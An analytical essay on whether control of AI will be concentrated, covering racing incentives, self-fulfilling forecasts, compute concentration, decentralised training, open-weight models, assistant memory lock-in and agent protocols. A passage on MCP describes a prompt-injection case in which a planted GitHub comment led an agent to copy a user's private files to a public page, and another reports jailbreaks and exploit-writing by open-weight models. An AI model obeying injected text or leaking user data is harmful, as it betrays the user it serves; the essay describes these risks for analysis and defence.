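Rushing earns a company one unit more than testing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. If a government fined companies 2 units for rushing, rushing would earn 2 instead of 4 when the rival tests, and 0 instead of 2 when the rival rushes. Testing would then be better by one unit in both cases, so both companies would test, even though they would be competing just as hard as before.

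The strongest version of the reply is about competition between countries, because no authority above them can impose a fine. A country that made its companies test for longer might fall behind one that did not. This is a serious obstacle to strict safety rules, and agreements between the main countries might be the only way around it.

The argument is much weaker when applied to who controls AI. Rivalry between countries does not determine how many suppliers each country has, or whether users can move their personal context from one assistant to another. Competition can even spread control if rivals quickly copy one another's models or release open-weight ones to win users. Where returns are increasing, as in Arthur's model, competition may ensure that one competitor comes to dominate without determining which one.

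Competition does make some choices much more expensive than others. If letting users switch assistants raised a company's costs by 2%, a modest rule could probably keep the option available, but if it doubled those costs, any country that required switching would be under constant pressure to drop the rule.

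## How predictions of inevitability influence what gets built

Competing companies have to guess what their rivals will do, so a widely believed prediction can change what they build. In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who also collected cases of multiple discovery, named this effect the "self-fulfilling prophecy". He used the term for an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

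A technology that appears only because enough people believed it was inevitable was in fact contingent.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Engineers say a device is possible, and a funder pays them to develop it. Managers then set deadlines, and rivals start their own programmes to avoid falling behind. By then, an engineer with doubts has to justify stopping. Van Lente and Arie Rip later described how membrane technology became a recognised field partly because its advocates had promised it would.

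One of van Lente's cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. In the 1980s Japan's public broadcaster promoted an analogue system as a world standard, and European governments and companies funded a rival analogue system to protect their electronics industry. Both lost to digital television, which an American company proposed in 1990. The belief that sharper television was coming helped to bring it about, but most people who held that belief wrongly expected it to be analogue.

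A forecast can fulfil itself by changing what companies expect their rivals to do. Suppose a company would lose $10 billion of business if its rival built a new technology and it did not. Building the technology costs $4 billion and protects that business, but earns nothing extra. The company should build if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will. If two such companies each put the chance at 30%, neither builds. If a confident forecast raises both estimates to 50%, both build, and each can point to the other as proof that the forecast was right. Together they have spent $8 billion to protect business that neither would have lost if both had stayed out.

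The forecast matters much less if the technology pays for itself. If it also brought in $6 billion from new customers, both companies would build it whatever each expected the other to do. And no forecast helps if the technology doesn't work. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, points out that the programme failed even by its own standards.

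Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. They think that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. That belief could plausibly explain how quickly and how much competitors invest, but it is a less plausible explanation for why anyone invests at all, because customers already pay a great deal for AI.

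### Moore's law as a shared target

For decades, the computer chip industry organised itself around a prediction. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the most economical number of components on a chip would double every year, from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975. According to Mollick (2006), Moore's reasoning was mainly about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each component cheaper, until the chip becomes so complex that too many copies contain a flaw. As manufacturing improves, the most economical number of components rises.

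Intel could keep to this schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines in time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes how Moore and his colleagues promoted Moore's law throughout the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps to coordinate the pace. Suppliers and their customers could then follow the same schedule, each expecting the other to be ready when a new machine was due.

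Lécuyer says that Moore designed his law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. But looking back in an interview that Mollick quotes, Moore doubted that anybody had been planning a business around his 1975 forecast. Both accounts could be right if the law became more useful to Intel later. The American chip industry published a national roadmap in 1994, after chips had already been improving rapidly for three decades, so the roadmaps cannot explain the early progress.

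That progress depended on physics and engineering. Manufacturers made larger chips, drew finer lines on them, arranged the circuits more cleverly and adopted new materials and processes. Engineers kept improving photolithography, which uses light to print circuits, though many had thought it would stop being useful by the mid-1980s. Other plans failed or ran late. Moore based part of his 1975 forecast on a new kind of memory chip, which failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. Intel later planned its "10-nanometre" chips for 2016 but did not sell them in large numbers until 2019, although it had every reason to keep to the schedule.

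Moore's law also looks more accurate in hindsight than it was. In 1975 Moore changed the predicted doubling time from one year to two. This cut the predicted increase over a decade from a thousandfold to 32-fold, but people often speak of a single law that has held since 1965. Moore's graph left out chips from 1965 to 1968 because he was plotting only those near the limit of what was possible. When his colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977, he presented it as a record of circuits in general. Mollick thinks Noyce's articles did much to make the trend look like a law of nature.

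### What senators thought the law could do

Beliefs about inevitability can also affect which policies lawmakers consider. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, sorting short passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses often raised three themes that senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI promotes American values.

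William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image and added that AI was "exploding" globally. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think no law could slow or meaningfully shape AI.

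This conclusion goes too far. Blumenthal had given up on a pause, but he still wanted regulation. He was complaining about the lack of rules, and within two months he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence. Booker also didn't get the genie metaphor from Dally, because he mentioned it at the first hearing, four months before Dally testified.

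Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry, counting ten of sixteen, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. It classes eight of them simply as industry, and five more have some past or present connection to industry. Leach gives typical quotations but doesn't count how often each theme came up. The study is good evidence that senators and witnesses talked this way, but it cannot show how many members of Congress agreed, or whether Congress would otherwise have passed a law.

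Governments can also call AI inevitable and still make different choices. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, describes a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but planned different paths for it. Bareis and Katzenbach warn that such promises can be hard to abandon, because people expect a return once a government has invested.

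Oldenburg and Papyshev examine three manifestos: one from people who fear AI will cause human extinction, one from an investor who wants to accelerate AI development, and one from critics of AI's present harms. They argue that all three camps treat AI's course as settled and so narrow the debate. But the first manifesto calls for international action to halt or strictly control AI, which would make no sense if nothing could stop it.

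### What AI company leaders have said

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) closely reads two essays from the autumn of 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barkett finds that both men distance themselves from hype and then make sweeping predictions. Both present AI as the next step in human progress. Altman, for example, writes that "deep learning worked", which leaves out the bets that particular companies made on it. Both admit there are risks but remain just as optimistic, and both describe a future that depends on companies like theirs without discussing those companies' commercial interests.

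Some of this evidence is weaker than Barkett suggests. In one important passage, Amodei says humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This claim is about politics and stops short of inevitability. Barkett also treats the essays' caution as a way of gaining credibility, so more cautious essays might have counted as evidence for the same theory.

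Barkett argues that two rivals would be unlikely to write such similar essays unless their companies' position in the industry pushed them to. But Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020, so the two men shared many ideas and colleagues. Barkett acknowledges that the study includes no comparable third company and no evidence of how readers reacted.

The essays also don't fully reflect what the two men say now. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still opposed a general pause. He evidently believes governments can affect how fast far more powerful AI arrives, though he may well think it is coming whatever they do.

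Asking for a slowdown can also serve a company's interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. But if critics consider both "nobody can stop AI" and "governments should slow AI down" self-serving, self-interest does little to explain why a leader says one rather than the other.

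### The assumptions behind the forecasts

Forecasters, like company leaders, disagree about how far AI will go. Fisher and Severini divide them into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. They trace the disagreement to three questions that technical knowledge alone cannot settle: whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down.

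The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree on the third question. Kurzweil expects technology as a whole to keep growing exponentially. Modis thinks such growth is usually the first half of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts almost the same way but can never exceed 1,000. They reach 32 and 31 after five years, 1,024 and 506 after ten, and 32,768 and 970 after fifteen.

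Sceptics can point to a study in which economists found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so maintaining the same rate of progress required more and more research. Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a lot to prove, including that exponential growth will continue. But AI could transform society even if its progress follows an S-curve, provided the curve levels off well above human ability.

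Fisher and Severini discuss prominent writers rather than surveying a representative group. Their work helps readers find the assumptions in an argument about AI, but it does not show how many experts hold each view or which view is right.

### Whether a speaker's interests matter

The AI Now Institute says that talk of AGI gives AI "a veneer of inevitability", because if one company does not build it, another supposedly will. This attracts investment and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz regards many executives' predictions as sales pitches, which come true if people believe them and buy the product. She recommends asking who would benefit from a prediction and what evidence supports it. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*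 (2026) reports a similar argument by Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling, that the appearance of technological determinism suits those who already have power over technology.

These are good reasons not to take an executive's word, but they do not make the prediction false. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an executive would predict AGI within five years if it were coming by then, and a 90% chance if it were not. The prediction is then almost worthless as evidence, and someone who had thought the chance of AGI was 30% should raise it only to about 31%, but they have no reason to lower it.

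It is better to look at what AI systems can do, and they have often improved faster than sceptics expected. In 2025 the AI Now Institute cited scholars who argued that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof introduced a completely new construction. But mathematicians can check a proof, and many other tasks have no such clear measure of success. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024, in a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, that on those tasks AI will mostly learn from how people act and so will not do better than they do.

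The AI Now Institute also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. These researchers could still be right, since developers have changed their methods as well as using more computing power. Rapid progress supports forecasts that powerful AI would arrive soon, but not the claim that AI has to take a particular form or belong to particular companies.

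### Forecasts of failure and of easy choice

Predictions that a technology will stall can be as wrong as predictions that it is inevitable. Modis fitted an S-curve to early figures for internet use and expected use to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92%. Predicting failure can also help cause it. In the 1970s, doubts about neural networks discouraged research on them. A government that expects AI to disappoint has as little reason to prepare rules for it as one that thinks AI is unstoppable.

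People also cannot avoid an outcome simply by refusing to believe in it. Véliz recalls that glasses with built-in cameras have failed before and says people can make them fail again. But Meta has since sold millions of pairs, and their wearers can still film people who refuse to buy them.

Customers of Merton's bank face the same problem. A customer who knows the rumour is false should still withdraw her money if she expects other customers to believe it. The United States largely ended such runs by ordinary depositors in the 1930s, when it began insuring their deposits. Customers no longer lost their savings if a bank failed, so they had much less reason to worry about what others believed.

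## Which parts of a distributed AI future are still open

Whether many parties can still share control of AI depends on resources as well as beliefs, and the resources needed differ greatly between the layers of distributed AI. Training the most capable models takes money and chips that few organisations have. But the rules for how agents interact are only a few years old, and programmers can still change them easily.

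### Training and the supply of chips

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Anyone who wants to catch up therefore has to compete with the leading companies for the same limited supply.

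The leading AI companies do not use most of this capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at only 20–30% of global AI computing in 2025. That figure leaves out Google, which trains its models on its own chips. A company can also stay ahead without most of the world's computing, as long as it can devote more to one model than its rivals can.

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, a factor of about 3.3 a year. The capacity that companies add worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If both trends continued, the largest site would grow by about 30% a year relative to the worldwide total. Only a few sites have held the record, so the difference in growth rates may not last, but these figures show no sign that computing is spreading out.

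Chips would matter less if better methods could replace them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders usually overestimated the number. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

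*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. That stage also uses computing power, so the scores are stronger evidence that developers benefit from using it in a new way than that they can do without it.

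Better algorithms let more developers reach any given level of ability, but they don't necessarily bring small developers closer to the frontier. Suppose a leading company has 100 units of computing and a university has one. An improvement that makes every unit ten times as effective gives them the equivalent of 1,000 and 10. The university can now train a model that used to require ten units, but the company still has a hundred times as much effective computing. The leaders may pull further ahead if they keep their best methods secret, or if finding those methods takes huge numbers of experiments.

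Some public and charitable projects train large models. In September 2026, a project called Marin began training one with 535 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and published its code and results as it went. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing. Simpson's *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026) describes a European project whose engineers adapted the first stage of training for a model with about a trillion parameters to shared public computers, something people had previously considered unfeasible. Both projects relied on a patron for computing and did not have to own a record-breaking data centre.

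### Training over the internet

Developers can also train one model at several sites, but this spreads control only if different people own the sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, across multiple clusters of chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run that a single company would control, drawing 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

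*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) contrasts this with training by volunteers who pool their computers over the internet, with nobody in overall control. The main obstacle is communication. Chips in a data centre constantly exchange corrections to the model over links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one set of corrections is 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take more than three hours to send it.

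*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a model of this size over ordinary internet links. Each participant trained for a while before sending an update, and the software compressed each update by a factor of more than 146. At that rate, 144 gigabytes shrinks to about one, which the same home connection could send in 80 seconds. Anyone could join or leave during the run, and the finished model was competitive with models of similar scale trained in data centres.

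*Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run in which 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics chips, trained the model Pluralis-8B in 40 days. The operators supplied a few machines of their own. The model learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in one place, although participants' machines kept failing.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Marin's model uses only 23 billion of its parameters at a time. The rule gives these rough totals.

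| Training run | Source of the computing | Parameters in use | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Volunteers, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Participants who joined over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin, if completed as planned | A foundation's gift | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

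Kaplan gives 10²⁶ operations as the ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models. Training a model at that ceiling would take about 40 times as much computing as Marin's model, 200 times as much as Covenant-72B and nearly 4,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found a similar gap for earlier projects, which used about a thousandth as much computing as centralised training.

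The Pluralis network would need about 1.3 million contributors to reach 10²⁶ operations in 40 days, even if it lost no efficiency as it grew. That many people own suitable graphics chips, but most would want a reason to lend them, and larger models are harder to divide among small machines. Training over the internet has become a practical way to make modest models, but it does not yet rival training at the frontier. It could become important if governments or companies restricted access to data centres.

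### How far open-weight models are behind

People who cannot train a model can still download an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the best open-weight model on 3 December. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

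The gap depends partly on when someone measures it. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. If a new open-weight model came out every 100 days, always 65 days behind, the gap would grow from 65 to 165 days between releases and average 115. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months since January 2026, which is compatible with Raschka's three.

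The gap also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap in cybersecurity in October 2026 using GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier when tested on separate hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Someone could therefore describe the same model as four months or almost seven months behind, depending on whether they cared about single skills or long projects.

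Public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on tests with public data and by eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers may be preparing their models for tests they can see. But the private tests may also happen to measure skills at which open-weight models are worse, so the comparison does not prove that anyone trained on the answers.

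None of these estimates can include models that companies keep to themselves. According to Faisal, the most capable model on Anthropic's published chart is one that only Anthropic's staff use. If a company uses a model internally for two months before selling access to it, the real gap is two months longer than the public one. The public gap is the relevant one for a business choosing a supplier, but it understates the lead that matters to anyone worried about who will control the most powerful AI.

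### Why companies give models away

A three-month gap lasts only as long as somebody keeps publishing good models. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that giving the weights away might still make sense, because companies with more computers could run the model and spread it much further than Moonshot could.

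Moonshot kept some control over Kimi K3. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million, according to Lambert (2026) in *Open Language Models*. Lambert also distinguishes open weights from open source, which includes the training data and code. A user can run and adapt a model with only its weights, but would need much more to build its successor.

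Other publishers have businesses that benefit from cheap models. Amazon, for example, rents out computers, so a good free model can bring it customers. A company that earns most of its money by selling access to its own model has the opposite incentive. Moonshot now has both incentives. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights, at the price OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If Moonshot acquired enough computers to serve everyone itself, it would have less reason to publish its weights.

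Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, but a few decisions by companies or governments could stop the release of new ones. The downloaded models would keep working, but after a year they would be about 15 months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. They would then be poor substitutes for the best closed models, though still useful for many ordinary tasks.

### Where people can run the models

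Most people could not run Kimi at home. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the new model is in the same class as its predecessor, K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights of a model that size would fill 1,400 gigabytes. A powerful consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80, so the weights alone would need 18 of them.

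Smaller models can run on ordinary machines. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted an assessment of two models OpenAI had just published, which rated the 20-billion-parameter model the most intelligent that could run on a consumer graphics chip and the 120-billion-parameter model the most intelligent that fitted on a single H100. That month, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer chips matched the frontier's performance within a year. If this still holds, someone at home can run AI roughly as good as last year's best without anyone's permission.

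People who want a newer model can rent it from one of many hosts, which gives them some independence even if they own no chips. Programmers can often switch hosts easily. Willison tried Kimi with a command that works with any service that follows OpenAI's conventions. A program written this way can move to another host by changing an address and the model's name, although its owner should still test whether the new model does the job as well.

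Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated the cost of one long simulated attack at $85 for two Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far as the others, so its cost is not directly comparable.

It is harder to say how much people use open-weight models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that Fireworks, a company that mainly hosts such models, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. The comparison favours Fireworks because its figure is from a later date and OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, open-weight models accounted for about a third of tokens by late 2025. These developers had chosen a service built for comparing models,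 so the share among all users is probably much lower.

Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up". By the time they make a task cheap, the best closed models can do something more valuable. Interconnects adds that most users of open-weight models choose from only a few of them. A business can switch hosts quite easily, but it may still depend on two or three developers for new models.

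### Who keeps an assistant's memories

Most people use AI through an assistant such as ChatGPT, whose maker also runs the model and stores the assistant's memory of each user. In Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* (2025), Alex Komoroske, who heads the software company Common Tools, accepts that centralised models may be inevitable because of their capital costs and economies of scale. He thinks the danger comes from bundling those models with that memory, which makes it hard for users to leave.

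Komoroske expects the trouble to develop in stages. An assistant first gathers memories to be more helpful. Its maker, which earns more when people use it more, then steers them towards sponsored content and eventually nudges them in ways they do not notice. In slides with the same title as the essay, Komoroske calls such an assistant "a double agent".

OpenAI did begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and said they would not influence its answers. But Komoroske's comparison with social media is imperfect, because every answer from an assistant uses expensive computing, while a social network can show someone another post for almost nothing. A company with many paying subscribers therefore has less reason to keep them talking. Komoroske also has a commercial interest here, since Common Tools is working on an alternative.

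The central claim still looks right, because a model does not need to store anything about its user. When an assistant uses a memory, its software usually finds a relevant note, such as "allergic to peanuts", and adds it to the text it gives the model along with the question. The notes could come from a different company or from the user's own computer. But a single company may make this work more smoothly, and people have often preferred convenience to independence, as they did when they left feed readers for Twitter.

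Users can already move some memories between assistants. ChatGPT lets users download their conversations, and Claude can import notes that another assistant writes out on request. Because the notes are in plain language, any capable model can read them. But users can't easily tell whether the notes are complete. European law gives people a right to transfer the data they provided to one company to another, but regulators have interpreted this right as excluding what the first company inferred from the data. If an assistant has concluded from two years of questions that its user is anxious about money, that conclusion may not be transferred.

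Komoroske wants people to be able not only to export their data but also to stop anyone else from seeing or analysing it without permission. This is difficult if the model runs on somebody else's computer, which normally has to read the data to answer. Special chips can keep data encrypted while a model uses it, so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and Apple has built a service with similar aims. Users would still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever checks the software.

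Leaving an AI assistant is easier in one respect than leaving a social network, because nobody else has to move. The person loses only the personal context it has stored, so lock-in would come mainly from the effort of replacing that context, which grows as more accumulates. After a month, someone could explain the essentials to a new assistant in an afternoon, but after ten years of medical questions, work and family plans, they might struggle to identify what it needs.

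### How agents connect to everything else

An agent also has to connect to its user's email, calendar and bank. If each of five assistants needed its own connection to each of 100 services, programmers would have to write 500 connections. With a shared protocol, they would only have to add support once to each assistant and each service, or 105 times in total.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, does this job. A service publishes a list of things it can do, such as searching for a message or creating an appointment. The assistant's software gives the model this list, carries out the model's request and adds the result to the model's input. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. Google had already given the Linux Foundation a separate protocol, Agent2Agent,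 which lets agents pass tasks to one another.

Competing companies share the basic rules of an open protocol for AI agents, as companies did for internet chat in its early days. But the protocol does not require any shop or other service to accept an agent's requests. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. If large shops, banks and email services admit only a few approved agents, the makers of those agents will have most of the control even though the protocol is public.

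Security problems could push in the same direction. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in an email or web page, which is called prompt injection. In May 2025, researchers at the company Invariant Labs planted such a command in a public comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When an agent connected through MCP read the comment, it copied information from its user's private files to a public page.

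An agent is most vulnerable to data theft when it can read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities makes theft much harder, but an assistant that handles email needs all three. Developers can have the agent ask the user to approve risky actions, although people who see fifty requests a day tend to stop reading them.

One response is to let a company inspect every connection, as Apple does with apps for its phones. This would keep out fraudulent services, but an honest email service would still deliver messages from dishonest people. It would also give that company the power to exclude competitors. Better technical defences would protect users and help keep the rules between agents open, because they would remove the best excuse for closing them.

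### Whether spreading control would be a good thing

Komoroske argues that even a well-meaning central system is dangerous, because it leaves no way to correct its mistakes or escape them. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a similar case in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*. He compares today's AI to the expensive computers of the 1960s, which many people hated until hobbyists helped create small, cheap ones. Barak concedes that the comparison fails in one respect, because AI systems are getting bigger, but he denies that this settles who will benefit from them or be in charge.

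Barak also distrusts appeals to safety. He points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, but that people later decided the loss of freedom had not been worth it. He would rather rely on checks and balances than on the goodness of a single company, government or AI. He also doubts that a society can reach a decentralised future by centralising power first.

These are strong arguments against a single controller, but they give weaker support to any particular way of spreading control. If a thousand companies adapt the same open-weight model, their systems will share many of its mistakes, so having many owners does not guarantee much variety.

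The case against distribution is strongest for model weights. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks in a test by the safety group SaferAI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got around the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI's experiments are also concerning. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same method did not work on Chrome.

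The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. As a precaution, Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing it. This was sensible, but other people can train the model further, and it is not yet clear how much work they would need to restore that ability.

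Openness also has benefits for security. Defenders can use the same open models as attackers to find and fix weaknesses, and researchers can study them in ways that closed developers do not allow. The gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models is a disadvantage for people who want the best open model, but it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same abilities. Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Claude Mythos Preview moot. But Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to the model, which is closed and has unusual hacking skills, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

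Oversight is easier when there are few developers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* explains that large data centres are easy to detect and belong to a small number of companies. But a training run spread over thousands of homes has no central point to inspect, and better algorithms make oversight harder still by reducing the computing a dangerous model would need.

A slowdown is also harder to arrange among many developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross them until they can monitor the models well enough. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping such a promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them kept it would be 77% with five companies but only 8% with 50. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent, but each additional developer still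 makes an agreement more fragile. Having few developers does not guarantee restraint either, because if only two companies are racing, each may see the other as the only obstacle to permanent control.

Considering the layers separately resolves much of this disagreement. The danger of misuse comes mainly from the weights of the most capable models. The danger of manipulation and dependence comes largely from personal context and the rules between agents. In those layers, letting users move their memories or choose another agent does little to help an attacker. A person can consistently want tight control of some model weights and complete freedom to change assistants. The two goals conflict only when a closed developer uses its control of the model to dictate terms in the other layers, for example by refusing to work with memories stored elsewhere.

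The table gives an assessment of each layer as of December 2026. It splits training into two cases because the most capable models need far more computing power than other useful models.

| Layer | State | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | Largely fixed in few hands for the next several years | Chips are scarce and concentrated, and the internet runs described here used at most about 1/200 of 10²⁶ operations | High |
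| Training other useful models | Open, with help from donors or governments | Marin and the European project train large models without a leading AI company | Moderate |
| Model weights | Open, but a few decisions could close it to new models | The best open-weight model is about three months behind, but few companies publish at that level | High that existing weights will stay available, low that new ones will keep coming |
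| Computers that run models | Open for developers and businesses, less so at home | Many hosts offer the same models, but the largest ones need more than a dozen data-centre chips | Moderate |
| Personal context | Closing | Memories build up with one company and exports may be incomplete, although plain-language notes are easy to move | Moderate |
| Rules between agents | Open | Rivals share MCP, but services can refuse agents and nobody has solved prompt injection | Low, because the rules are so new |

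## How to choose when it is unclear what is still open

Some layers of AI are still open, but nobody knows for how long, and anyone who waits for better evidence may miss the period when they are easy to change. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) called this the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to be sure they should. By the time they know, control is "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that groups that benefit from the technology have formed around it and resist new controls.

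The dilemma is not always so strict. With cookies, engineers knew enough to limit tracking while it was still easy, but Netscape and Microsoft had little reason to cooperate.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought people could overcome the dilemma. He advised them to spend less effort on predicting a technology's effects and to choose technologies that let them correct their mistakes. Genus and Stirling explain that this means keeping several options available and preferring those with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistake. If nobody knows the control cost, an option with low fixed costs is safer because abandoning it wastes less money.

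Collingridge also listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The largest AI data centres have all four. A government could easily repeal a rule that lets people export an assistant's memories if the rule turned out badly, because it has none of these signs.

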